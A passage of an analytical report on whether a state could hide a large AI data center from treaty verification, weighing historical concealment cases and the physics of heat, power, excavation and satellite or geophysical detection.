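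People in Cuba saw much of the deployment. Missile carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes in small towns, and soldiers sometimes had to move or demolish a shack so that a carrier could turn. Soviet and Cuban officials discredited the resulting rumors by leaking accurate information through exile groups that the CIA did not trust. According to a former Cuban intelligence officer, Cuba also intercepted about 17,000 letters about the deployment and let them reach Miami in late September, correctly expecting the CIA to ignore them. American analysts had already heard many false stories about weapons in caves and bunkers, which made the true reports easy to dismiss.

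People on the ground often gave the decisive cue in the nuclear cases. Many also gave correct information in Cuba, but analysts had no good way to separate it from the rest.

The deception hid the number of troops particularly well. The July 1962 plan called for 50,874 men, and about 41,900 were in Cuba by late October. The Americans estimated roughly 10,000, about a quarter of the actual number.

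The first missiles arrived at the port of Mariel on September 8. On October 14 a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, flew over the San Cristóbal area, where the first missile unit was setting up. The pilot took 928 photographs in six minutes, and they gave Washington its first confirmation of the missiles. The five-week delay was partly due to American officials' worry, after early September, that Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles would shoot down a U-2. They kept the planes away from western Cuba until the October flight.

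The sites were easy to recognize once a plane flew over them. They had no fences or walls, and each launcher stood on a large concrete slab among buildings, fuel trucks and hundreds of meters of thick cable. Cuba's sparse woods could not cover so much equipment, although one Soviet official had promised that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. The crews did not try to hide the missiles from aircraft until President Kennedy announced the discovery on October 22. They then covered the missiles with nets and tarpaulins and daubed the canvas with mud or paint.

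Cuba is weak evidence that thorough camouflage fails, because the crews skipped most of what the 1961 article recommended. But it shows that a secret plan can fail at its last stage when the people who approve it misjudge what a site will look like from above.

American photographs never confirmed that nuclear warheads were in Cuba. By one account, a single ship delivered 99 of them on October 4. American intelligence missed the nuclear torpedoes, the tactical nuclear weapons and the troop numbers, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022).

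The ships hid the missiles better than the launch sites did because a freighter looks much the same carrying missiles in its hold as it does carrying wheat. Each voyage also lasted less than three weeks and took place amid ordinary trade. A launch site needs specific equipment arranged outdoors in a specific way, and it stays in place. The warheads remained hidden even on land because they were small enough to keep out of view.

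A data center's chips can travel as ordinary freight and work indoors, but the cooling equipment and power supply they depend on are much harder to hide.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest precedent for hiding a forbidden activity in a building with a plausible civilian use. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for pharmaceuticals and biotechnology. Biopreparat made some medical products, but its main purpose was to develop biological weapons and prepare to mass-produce them. The convention had no inspection system that might have tested the cover story.

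Biopreparat could use this cover because weapons and medicines need similar equipment. A factory can use a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria, to make an antibiotic, a pesticide or anthrax. The weapons plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, operated under the cover of a civilian enterprise that made products such as pesticides. In a war, the plant could have made about 300 tons of anthrax agent within a year.

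Satellite images of suspected Soviet biological weapons sites showed large buildings, fences and bunkers, but they could not show what was in the fermenters. They were more useful where the program had to work outdoors. American analysts came to suspect Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea partly because aerial and satellite photographs showed what looked like a test range.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this credible for years. The Soviet leadership moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in response to the accident.

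Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, gave the first detailed account of the organization after he defected to Britain in 1989. By then it had existed for about 15 years and employed tens of thousands of people. British and American specialists visited four of its sites in January 1991. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, they found a steel chamber with dents that suggested explosive tests, but their hosts denied any weapons work. Ken Alibek, a former director of the Stepnogorsk plant, defected to the United States in 1992. An American team entered the plant in 1995 and saw its 20,000-liter fermenters.

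Biopreparat shows that a good cover can last well over a decade, and that visitors may leave with strong suspicions but no admission. A state would find it harder to hide a data center this way. Stepnogorsk kept most of its capacity in reserve for wartime, but AI chips are useful to a cheater only while they run, and running chips give off heat. Inspectors who got inside would also find it easier to recognize thousands of AI chips than to tell what a fermenter had once held.

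### Covers over missiles and submarines

Soviet shipyards built ballistic missile submarines inside large halls, notably at Severodvinsk on the White Sea. The halls hid the work, but every submarine eventually had to be launched, and American satellites could then count it. A finished data center can stay inside its building, so analysts don't get the same chance to count it.

The United States also put shelters over its Minuteman missile silos while crews upgraded them, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union complained that these shelters interfered with verification. The 1972 SALT I agreement on offensive missiles and the ABM Treaty on missile defenses, signed the same year, banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification by satellite, so a cover could itself be a breach. The ban applied only to what the agreements limited, which was a shrinking share of what mattered to the strategic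 balance, according to a Cold War study released by the NRO, the American spy satellite agency.

Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the United States and the Soviet Union verified some early agreements without inspections, relying on satellites and presumably spies. This worked for missile silos, which are large and fixed, and which both sides had promised to leave visible. That success is much weaker evidence that satellites would find a facility whose owner had made no such promise or was breaking it.

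China's recent missile silos show how a cover can attract attention. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen matched a short video of an exercise, shown on Chinese state television, to satellite images and found an unknown missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometers. Inflatable domes, like those that cover tennis courts in winter, stood over new silos there to protect the work from desert weather and hide it from satellites.

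The domes were also distinctive. Within a month in 2021, Korda and other researchers used them to find three more fields in northern China, with room for 320 silos. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the finds. Analysts could not see the work under the domes, but they could tell where the silos were and how many China was building.

China had repeated the same cover hundreds of times, a practice Matsulenko and colleagues warned against. Once researchers had identified one dome, they knew what to look for in the rest of the country. They would have the same advantage in finding a series of data centers hidden under identical covers, but not a single one under an unusual cover.

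Cold War engineers also built decoys to fool sensors other than cameras. Beaumont cites dummies that gave off heat, light and radio energy, and arrays of lamps that imitated factories or military bases at night. Such decoys cost more than a painted mock-up, and someone has to keep them running as long as the enemy is watching.

It is hard to tell how often Soviet concealment succeeded. In a 1983 directive, quoted in part by the Federation of American Scientists, President Reagan wrote that maskirovka had enjoyed "previously unsuspected success". Many of the discoveries behind this judgment came only after analysts reexamined intelligence from many earlier years. Some deceptions had therefore worked at the time but were discovered later because the evidence was still in the archive.

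### Which practices suit a data center

Soviet deceptions often had to last only a short time. The false trenches in the Caucasus had to fool German pilots for one morning, and Khrushchev planned to reveal the Cuban deployment himself in November 1962. A hidden data center might have to operate for years if the limit on computing were loose. Under a strict limit, a forbidden computation could finish in a day or so, but the site would usually still have to stay secret throughout its construction.

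Hiding during satellite passes suited both Sozinov's radars and India's test preparations because crews could cover, move or switch off what they wanted to hide. Data center operators could pause their chips, losing computing time, but they could not remove their cooling equipment. They would also have to pause far more often than Sozinov's crews did because, according to Korda, some companies can now image the entire globe every day at 50-centimeter resolution.

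Nets and paint can stay up for years if crews maintain them. On a data center, they could break up the outline of a roof or a row of generators. They would be less effective at hiding cooling equipment, which has to exchange large amounts of heat with its surroundings. A cover that looked out of place could also prompt questions about the site, as the Chinese domes did.

Decoys are poorly suited to hiding data centers. In a war, a dummy battery is useful because the enemy wastes bombs on it. Under an agreement, a dummy data center might waste a challenge inspection, but it would also bring inspectors into the country and give them a reason to look harder. To fool thermal sensors, it would have to release about as much heat as the real site.

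Strict isolation kept the Cuban operation secret. Officers banned letters, calls and shore leave, and guards watched the ports. Troops tolerated this for weeks, but engineers who run a site for years are harder to isolate because they have families and may change jobs. The Biopreparat case suggests that one senior defector can expose a whole organization.

The best way to hide a permanent plant is in a plausible building with an ordinary cover story. Staff don't have to stage anything each day, and the building looks innocent whenever a satellite passes. But the cover story has to account for everything that leaves the building, including heat. That was much easier for a fermentation plant than it would be for tens of megawatts of chips.

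A state could house a data center in a building that looks like an ordinary factory and also use the method that worked on the CIA in 1962, feeding analysts so many false or discredited reports that they doubt the true one. Checking a tip in Cuba meant risking a plane and its pilot. Today an analyst can order a satellite image of any address for a modest sum, which makes the method much less effective at hiding a site with visible cooling towers. If the site looks like an ordinary factory, though, the image may not help the analyst tell which tip is true.

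## Why are heat and electricity the hardest parts to disguise?

A cover story for a data center has to explain its heat, because almost all the electricity that enters the building leaves as heat. Many factories ship some of their energy out in their products. An aluminum smelter, for example, stores part of its electricity as chemical energy in the metal. A data center produces information, which carries practically no energy. If its chips, fans and pumps draw a constant 100 MW, the site has to release 100 MW of heat.

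A roof or a mountain can change where this heat emerges and how warm the nearby surfaces get, but it can't reduce the amount. More efficient cooling equipment helps only slightly, because it draws less power itself. A state could send the heat to homes through a district heating network, which would give it an innocent use, but in summer the site would have to release most of it elsewhere.

### Where 100 MW of heat could go

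A 100 MW site could run roughly 70,000 H100s. Its heat can go into air, evaporating water, a river or lake, or rock. Real designs often combine these, but the estimates below assume that the load is constant and all the heat goes into one of them.

Air is available everywhere but holds little heat. A cubic meter absorbs about 18 kilojoules when it warms by 15 °C, so fans would have to move about 5,500 cubic meters every second to remove 100 megawatts of heat. At an exhaust speed of 5 meters per second, the exhaust openings would need a total area of 1,100 square meters, equal to a square 33 meters on each side. The intakes would need a similar area. From above, an analyst would see rows of fans or large grilles.

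Data centers need large openings because they release their heat in lukewarm air. A furnace can release the same amount of heat through an ordinary chimney, because exhaust that is 500 °C warmer than its surroundings needs only 3 percent as much air. Chips can't run very hot, and hotter exhaust would warm the equipment around it and make the site easier to see in thermal images. Faster air would also fit through smaller openings, but the fans would use much more power and make more noise.

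Evaporative cooling takes up much less space. At the Omaha building that Epoch AI measured, 14 fans provided an estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, so seven fans of that size, with a combined area of about 170 square meters, could handle 100 MW. But the site would need a large water supply. Each kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules as it turns to vapor, so removing 100 MW of heat would evaporate about 3,500 cubic meters a day, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. The towers also need extra water to flush out salts. In cold or humid weather, the vapor would form white plumes that optical satellites can photograph.

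Cooling towers can look out of place even at a 10 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover roughly 2,000 square meters. They cite an American survey in which 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside such a small hall would be unusual. The survey leaves out factories, however, and the towers would be less unusual in an industrial district.

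A river could absorb the heat with little equipment above ground. Removing 100 MW while warming the water by 5 °C would take about 4.8 cubic meters of water per second, which a single buried pipe less than two meters across could carry. A pumping station would probably remain visible, as it did at Al Kibar, and so would a patch of warm water at the outlet, which might stay free of ice in winter. The patch would fade as the water mixed, and a river carrying 100 cubic meters per second would be only 0.24 °C warmer once fully mixed.

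Still water makes the heat easier to detect. Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 MW released into calm fresh water could warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when a warm upper layer keeps the heat from mixing downward. They put natural variation in the calmer parts of the ocean at 0.3 to 0.5 °C. They also cite researchers who used satellites to follow warm water from a 5,900 MW South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers. That doesn't show that analysts could follow the plume from a data center, because a nuclear plant discharges about twice its electrical output as heat, in this case roughly 80 times the 150 MW in the example.

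Rock is the only heat sink that would leave no outlet at the surface, but it conducts heat slowly. Each square meter of a flat rock wall absorbs roughly 2kΔT√(t/πα) of heat, where k is the rock's conductivity, ΔT is how much warmer the wall is than the rock's natural temperature, t is time, and α is the conductivity divided by the heat capacity per cubic meter. For granite-like rock, k is about 2.5 watts per meter per degree and the heat capacity is about 2.1 megajoules per cubic meter per degree. If the wall stays 20 °C above its natural temperature for a year, it absorbs an average of about 9 watts per square meter.

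At that rate, 100 MW would need about 11 square kilometers of wall. A tunnel 10 meters wide and 10 meters high would have to be about 270 kilometers long. Tunnels absorb heat somewhat better than flat walls, which might reduce the length to around 200 kilometers, but a second year of operation would require more rock. Digging 200 kilometers of tunnel would produce about 20 million cubic meters of waste rock. In practice, a large underground data center would still need vents, towers or water pipes.

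### A centrifuge hall gives off far less heat

Iran's hidden enrichment plants had very little heat to hide, which limits their value as precedents for a hidden data center. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). It takes about 5,000 SWU to turn natural uranium into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. Commonly published figures for commercial centrifuge plants are around 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. A hall that produced one bomb's worth of uranium each year would use about 250,000 kilowatt-hours, an average of about 29 kilowatts.

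About 20 H100s, including their servers and cooling, would use the same amount of power. Cruder centrifuges and supporting equipment would use more, but even a plant that needed ten times as much would draw less than 300 kilowatts. The table rounds the basic figure to 30 kilowatts and uses the same cooling assumptions for all three sites.

| What the site would need | 100 MW data center | 10 MW data center | 30 kW centrifuge hall |
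|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust opening, if air takes the heat | 1,100 m² | 110 m² | 0.3 m² |
| Water per day, if evaporation takes it | 3,500 m³ | 350 m³ | 1 m³ |
| River water per second, if a river takes it | 4.8 m³ | 0.48 m³ | 1.4 liters |
| Tunnel wall for one year, if rock takes it | 11 km² | 1.1 km² | 3,300 m² |

A centrifuge hall could release its heat through one small vent, or even into the surrounding rock, since about 80 meters of tunnel ten meters wide and ten meters high has 3,300 square meters of surface. The smaller data center in the table produces more than 300 times as much heat as the hall.

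Natanz and Fordow are useful evidence of how a state might hide construction, purchases and staff, but much less useful for judging whether it could hide a running data center. Syria's reactor and Iraq's calutrons at Tarmiya are closer comparisons, but the reactor never started and the calutrons had barely begun to run. Of these sites, only Krasnoyarsk-26 released as much heat as a large data center for years, and American intelligence found it.

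### What thermal imaging can settle

Thermal satellites measure the temperature of surfaces. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) explains that hot pavement in a city is therefore not the same as hot air. At data centers, warm exhaust air is nearly transparent to a thermal camera, so analysts mainly look for the fans, coils and roofs that the air heats. An insulated data hall may look no warmer than a warehouse even when the coolers beside it are clearly warm.

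Landsat's 100-meter thermal pixels blend this equipment with everything around it. If 1,100 square meters of exhaust surfaces within one pixel are 15 °C warmer than their surroundings, they raise the pixel's average temperature by about 1.7 °C. At a 10 MW site, the increase is about 0.2 °C. On a sunny day, the temperature difference between a dark roof and a lawn can be much larger than either increase.

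Landsat can still show a large data center when researchers know where to look. A poster from HAQAST (2025), a NASA team that applies satellite data to air quality and health, includes a Landsat 8 image in which the QTS Atlanta 1 data center is visibly warmer than its surroundings. A single image doesn't show how much of this warmth comes from the machines and how much from sunlight on the large roof.

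Pabian warns against assuming that a place that looks warm in a thermal image is heated from inside. He compared Landsat thermal images of two nuclear buildings at Yongbyon in North Korea with one of a walled triangle of sand at a US naval base near San Diego. All three places looked warm. He thought the Yongbyon buildings were probably warm because of heating inside, but the sun had heated the sand. Software had also smoothed the images, which made the middle of the triangle look hottest even though the sand was probably about the same temperature throughout.

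One of the Yongbyon buildings was a uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges use only modest amounts of electricity, but the plant may still have looked warm because any occupied building may be heated. Thermal imaging can therefore draw attention to a building that uses little power, but warmth alone isn't enough to identify what is inside.

Pabian would prefer thermal images taken at night, when the sun isn't heating the ground. Repeated images could also help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center's temperature may stay within a narrow range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. Other industries also run day and night, so this pattern would narrow the search without identifying a data center. Landsat 8 and 9 together revisit a place only once every eight days, according to *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), a dataset for research on urban heat.

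SatVu's satellites show much more detail. With pixels 3.5 meters across, the exhaust surfaces of the 100 MW example would fill about 90 pixels, and those of a 10 MW site about nine. The camera on the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, could detect temperature differences of less than 2 °C, according to the World Meteorological Organization's instrument database entry, *HotSat Imager*. Exposed cooling equipment 15 °C warmer than its surroundings should be easy to see at this resolution.

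The best-known example is a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, where computers run constantly to earn bitcoin. SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of the site that December, claiming that it showed distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and made clear which parts were active. BBC's *HotSat-1* reported that the camera on SatVu's HotSat-1 satellite had stopped working six months after launch, so Space.com concluded in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* that the image was most likely taken in 2023. SatVu didn't name the mine, but Riot Platforms owns a 700 MW site in Rockdale.

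A thermal camera records only the outside of a building. An analyst can infer from warm coolers and transformers that machines are running inside, as long as that equipment is exposed and belongs to the building in question. A SatVu executive overstated this in Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, claiming that such images let customers see what is happening underneath a structure. The Rockdale mine was also an easier target than a disguised data center would be, because it was enormous, its owner wasn't hiding it, and SatVu knew where to point the camera.

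SatVu has since reported that its HotSat-2 satellite imaged an oil refinery in Santiago de Cuba on April 25, 2026, two days before the Cuban government announced that the refinery had restarted. This case is more relevant because the government had not yet confirmed the restart. But the refinery was a known site, and SatVu, which sells the images, chose which successes to publicize.

Searching for an unknown site would be much harder than checking a known one. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) gives the size of a scene as 16 square kilometers, so covering a country the size of China once would take about 600,000 scenes. Analysts could restrict the search to industrial areas or places with enough electricity, but they would still find many factories that give off heat for ordinary reasons.

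Thick cloud blocks the infrared radiation that thermal cameras record, so SatVu's claim on the same page that its monitoring works regardless of weather can't be true. Teague and colleagues list the resulting gaps among the main limits of thermal satellites. Wind and rain also cool surfaces, so equipment may look less active than it is.

HotSat-2 has another limitation for water-cooled sites. It records mid-wave infrared radiation, while satellites that measure absolute water temperature compare two longer wavelengths to correct for moisture in the atmosphere. Teague and colleagues point out that those satellites have much coarser resolution. HotSat-2's limitation hardly matters for finding a hot fan, which an analyst can compare with the roof next to it, but it matters more for detecting a river that is slightly too warm or calculating how much heat a site releases.

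Thermal imaging is therefore most useful for checking a particular site that is already under suspicion. Warm machinery outside a supposedly empty warehouse every night for months would call for an explanation from the owner. A cool image is weaker evidence that nothing is hidden there, because the heat may be carried away by water or released some distance away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly predicts that infrared images will help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

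### Supplying the electricity

A 100 MW site on the public grid needs high-voltage lines and transformers. Iraq buried the line to Tarmiya, and a state could do the same for a data center. But the long trench would leave disturbed ground until plants grew back. The cable would also have to start at a power station or substation, where analysts might notice more equipment than the known customers need.

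Wasil and colleagues suggest that a country could also look for the site in grid records obtained through espionage, or use devices to measure activity on the grid. A data center would appear as a large load that barely changes between day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants have similar loads, as do cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW, and the largest use up to 500 MW each. A state could also run its data center on a factory's existing connection.

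A cheating state would probably control its own utilities and could falsify their records. It could also generate electricity off the grid, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a relatively straightforward way to evade power monitoring at any scale. They argue that power monitoring and satellite images complement each other because a site missed by one may show up in the other. Off-grid generation removes the evidence in utility records, but satellites are more likely to detect the site because of the added heat and equipment.

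A simple gas turbine turns about 35 to 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so generating 100 MW for a data center releases another 150 to 185 MW as heat, mostly in exhaust gas at several hundred degrees. The data center then turns the 100 MW of electricity into heat, so together they would release 250 to 285 MW. More efficient power plants waste less fuel but need extra boilers and cooling equipment.

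The fuel supply is also hard to hide. The turbines would burn roughly 600,000 to 700,000 cubic meters of natural gas per day, which would normally require a pipeline. On diesel, they would need about 500 tonnes a day, or around 20 tanker trucks. A few trucks are unremarkable at most factories, but analysts with frequent satellite images could notice 20 deliveries every day for a year.

The turbines don't have to stand beside the data center. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, xAI installed them just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A government that separated the two would have an ordinary-looking power station in one place and a data hall without generators in another. It would still have to connect them with a cable and explain who was using the power.

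A roof over the turbines would hide their shape, but their exhaust would still need a way out. SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026) describes how the imagery firm AllSource Analysis used HotSat-2 to examine a gas export terminal in Texas and found a limited but clearly discernible heat signal from the terminal's power plant. This is again the satellite operator's own account of a known site, but the physical basis is sound because a hot exhaust stack contrasts more strongly with its surroundings than a lukewarm cooling fan does.

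### Could a state generate 100 MW in secret?

Scher and Thiergart say it would not be easy to secretly set up hundreds of megawatts of reactor power for a data center, but that it "seems feasible" for a state. They note that American naval reactors produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and that at least 100 of them exist.

They consider a training run spread across many sites. They estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s would need about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and doubt that power use would reveal a site that small. Their argument is therefore stronger for many small sites than for a single 100 MW site.

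The strongest argument for reactors is that they need so little fuel. Generating 100 MW of electricity for a year consumes only a little over 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and naval reactors can run for years between refuelings, so the site would need no gas pipeline or daily convoy of fuel trucks. Only the few countries that build naval reactors have this option, but they include the United States and China.

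Cooling is the biggest problem. A reactor like this turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it would produce about 300 MW of heat to supply 100 MW of power. All 300 MW would have to leave the reactor or the data center as heat. Removing it with river water that warmed by 5 °C would take about 14 cubic meters of water per second. Ships and submarines are surrounded by seawater, but a reactor moved inland would need cooling towers or a large supply of water.

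Reactors are also hard to disguise during construction, and this one would be ten times as powerful as the smallest that could support a weapons program. A state could instead take a finished reactor from a shipyard, but many naval reactors use much of their output to turn propellers, so it might have to add generators. It would also need a power line from the reactor to the data center.

A naval base might provide the best cover, because analysts already expect reactors, warm water and tight security there. But foreign intelligence services watch these bases closely, and might ask why a submarine had stayed at its pier for a year or why crews were laying heavy cables to a new building.

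Generating power secretly is therefore possible at 100 MW, but it replaces one trace with several others. It is much more plausible at 10 MW, where diesel turbines would need about two truckloads of fuel a day and the whole site would release 25 to 29 MW of heat, an amount not unusual for a factory.

Newer chips could bring more computing within this range. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued, a computing load that needs 100 MW today would need about 10 MW in five years. A state could benefit only if it kept obtaining new chips, which the proposed agreements would try to prevent.

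## Could a large data center be hidden underground?

Rock can completely hide a data hall, but the hall still needs electricity and has to release its heat. Companies already run data centers in old mines and bunkers. Because they advertise these sites, the sites are good evidence of what engineers can build underground, but weak evidence of what a state could keep secret.

### Data centers already in mines and bunkers

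The best-known data center in a former bunker is Pionen, which the Swedish internet provider Bahnhof opened in 2008, 30 meters below Stockholm. In an interview in *The Art of the Data Center* (Alger, 2012), the operator said that Bahnhof had to blast out another 4,000 cubic meters of rock, work that took almost two years.

Pionen is tiny. Data Center Map's *Bahnhof*, a directory entry, gives it 0.8 MW of power and 500 square meters of server space. Eaton's *A rock-solid data center, 30 meters below Stockholm*, a supplier's page, supports the power figure, since it describes two backup power units rated for about 1 MW together.

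Bahnhof also considered using the rock for cooling, but chose outside air and conventional coolers after its advisers warned that it would have to drill under several hundred homes and would eventually warm the whole mountain. The warning about heat fits the earlier estimate of how slowly rock absorbs it.

The storage company Iron Mountain runs a larger site in a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania. Iron Mountain's *Western Pennsylvania Data Center* lists 15.5 MW of capacity and about 30,700 square meters of floor, 67 meters underground. Pumps carry the heat to an underground reservoir. The company gives the reservoir's area as 100 acres, but *Iron Mountain Data Centers*, a page from the US Department of Energy's Better Buildings Solution Center, gives 35 acres.

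A reservoir of that size can't absorb 15.5 MW indefinitely. If it covers 35 acres and averages 3 meters deep, the full load would warm it by about 0.75 °C a day unless heat escaped. But the Department of Energy page reports a steady water temperature all year, so either the real load is much lower or heat is escaping. In 2018 Iron Mountain added a chiller plant on the surface, where a satellite could photograph it.

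The closest precedent for a large hidden facility is the Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former olivine mine beside a fjord in western Norway. The investment company 3i Infrastructure, which agreed in March 2026 to buy a majority stake, reports 37 MW in operation and 43 MW under construction. This capacity uses only one of the mine's six levels. Oladimeji (2026) gives the total floor area as up to 120,000 square meters, in 75 halls. Data Center Map's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* lists roofs 19 meters high, roads that let trucks drive all the way in, and a supply of 8 °C seawater.

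| Site | Power | Location | Where the heat goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen | 0.8 MW | Bunker, 30 meters deep | Outside air |
| Iron Mountain, Boyers | 15.5 MW | Limestone mine, 67 meters deep | Underground reservoir and surface chillers |
| Lefdal | 37 MW, with 43 MW under construction | One level of a six-level mine | Seawater |

Lefdal will have 80 MW after its current expansion, enough for roughly 60,000 H100s. A state with a similar mine could probably run a 100 MW data center in it without new engineering. But few mines have so much empty space next to deep, cold water, and foreign analysts could use old maps and mining records to identify many of those that do.

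Companies announced other underground designs in 2026 but have not yet built them. Salivio (2026), in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*, describes an American company's plan for a data center of up to 1,000 MW on 30 acres that would not use grid electricity. The company has not tested its claims in the field and hopes to sign its first agreements in early 2027. If the site released its heat into air, on the same assumptions as the earlier 100 MW example, it would need about 11,000 square meters of exhaust openings and the same area of intakes. Together, the openings would cover nearly a fifth of the plot.

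ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports a smaller plan by two American companies, Traysar and Armada, to explore putting data center modules underground for military and other critical uses. Traysar has a truck-mounted drilling rig, and Armada makes the modules in sizes up to 10 MW. A 10 MW module could power roughly 7,000 H100s. So far, the companies have only announced the plan.

### How much rock a new hall would produce

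Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100-equivalents implies about 20,000 square meters for 100,000. If the hall were 8 meters high, and plant rooms and access tunnels doubled the volume, crews without an existing mine to use would have to remove 320,000 cubic meters of solid rock.

Broken rock takes up more space than solid rock because of the gaps between the pieces. If the rock swells by half, the spoil comes to 480,000 cubic meters. At 15 cubic meters per truck, that is 32,000 truckloads, or 44 a day for two years. A heap 10 meters high would cover almost five hectares.

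The floor area is the least certain of these assumptions. It implies about 7 kilowatts of equipment and cooling per square meter, compared with 1.6 at Pionen and 0.5 at Iron Mountain's site. Modern AI racks are dense enough for this if the cooling can remove the heat. At Pionen's density, the same computing would need more than four times as much floor, and excavation would produce correspondingly more spoil.

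A hall for 10,000 H100-equivalents would produce a tenth as much spoil, or four or five truckloads a day for two years, which is far less than many quarries send out.

Analysts can measure a heap of excavated rock from satellite images taken at different angles, and track its growth with repeated images. But the lack of a heap doesn't rule out digging, because crews may have taken the rock away for ordinary uses such as concrete, roads and harbor walls.

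Using an existing mine avoids most of this evidence. Lefdal's halls have six times the floor area in the example, and miners dug them before the site became a data center. A state might still have to widen some passages, but even the 4,000 cubic meters of rock that Bahnhof removed at Pionen would fill only about 400 trucks.

A genuine tunnel project would also make the hall's spoil easier to hide, because analysts already expect spoil from the tunnels. Digging two parallel road tunnels, each 10 kilometers long with a cross-section of 80 square meters, would remove 1.6 million cubic meters of rock, and the hall would add 20 percent.

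To notice the extra rock, an analyst would need the road plans, precise measurements of the heaps and a good estimate of how much the rock swells when it is dug out. If the swelling could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, the expected spoil from the road alone could vary by 480,000 cubic meters, as much as the hall would produce. Even a good estimate of the excavated volume would not reveal what the space was for, as the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri showed.

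### What stays visible after the digging

An underground data center needs a road and at least one entrance, or portal, large enough for equipment. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes a single road leading to Iron Mountain's site, where the company advertises 120 parking spaces and loading docks for full-size trucks. A working mine also has a portal, a road and trucks, so analysts would have to look for changes, such as heavy traffic at a mine that stopped selling ore years ago.

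Ventilation is harder to explain away at a large site. By the earlier estimate, releasing 100 MW of heat into air needs about 1,100 square meters of exhaust openings, while Pionen's 0.8 MW needs only about 9. Mine shafts are rarely large enough to vent 100 MW, because mining companies size them for workers and machinery. A site cooled by seawater or a river needs much less air, so analysts would look for a pumping station and a warm-water outlet instead.

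Power cables can run through the portal or a buried duct, so the substation that feeds them may reveal more than the entrance. A substation supplying 150 MW to an abandoned mine would be very hard to explain, but a large working mine may already use tens of megawatts for crushers, hoists and pumps.

Analysts can also check whether the ground has moved by comparing radar echoes from two satellite passes over the same place. This method, called radar interferometry, can detect vertical shifts of a few millimeters in good conditions. How far digging lowers the surface depends mainly on the type of ground. A tunnel 10 meters wide and 30 meters deep in clay would lower the surface by about 2 centimeters if the soil closed in by 1 percent of the tunnel's volume. Well-supported chambers 100 meters down in granite would probably lower it by a millimeter or less, so the method is least useful in hard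 rock, which is the best place for a large hall.

### Finding the cavity itself

Geologists have several ways to find empty space in rock, but the useful ones work from the ground or low-flying aircraft. The distances below are rough and depend on local geology.

Gravity is slightly weaker above a cavity because air has replaced denser rock. Suppose the 320,000 cubic meters in the example form one flat void, 200 meters on each side and 8 meters high, in rock with a density of 2.7 tonnes per cubic meter. At a depth of 100 meters, the void would reduce gravity directly overhead by about 300 microgal. One microgal is roughly a billionth of normal gravity, and good portable instruments can detect a change of about 10 microgal.

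At a depth of 300 meters, the reduction in gravity would be about 60 microgal, and natural differences in rock density can easily cause changes that large. Horizontal distance matters even more. One kilometer to the side of the shallower void, the effect would be less than 1 microgal, so surveyors would have to walk over the site itself.

In a seismic survey, crews shake the ground or set off small explosions and record how the waves return. This can reveal cavities several hundred meters down. But a 100-hertz wave in granite is about 50 meters long, and an underground site usually consists of chambers perhaps 15 or 20 meters wide, separated by rock pillars. The survey would probably show that something interrupts the rock, but not a clear floor plan.

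Seismometers can also pick up blasting, sometimes from tens of kilometers away. This is the only method here that might work without access to the site, but it works only during construction, and mines and quarries blast too.

Electromagnetic methods vary widely in how deep they reach. Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the ground and records the echoes. It might work to a depth of about 30 meters in dry granite, but only a few meters in wet clay. Lower frequencies can reach hundreds of meters, and mining companies use them from aircraft to find ore. These surveys mainly detect materials that conduct electricity, so the rails, pipes and cables in a tunnel may be easier to find than the empty space around them.

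The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors use gravity, seismic and electromagnetic surveys at a suspected test site. An AI agreement could include the same right. The surveys would help most when inspectors already suspected a particular hill and thought their hosts were showing them only some of the tunnels.

None of these surveys can show what a cavity contains. A few thousand tonnes of servers would make almost no difference to a gravity reading when some 860,000 tonnes of rock are missing. Sensitive instruments nearby might detect the hum of transformers, but mines and metro lines have transformers too. A cavity is much stronger evidence of a hidden data center if it also has a large power supply or heat output that the owner can't explain.

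### Why the 2026 drone strikes make digging less suspicious

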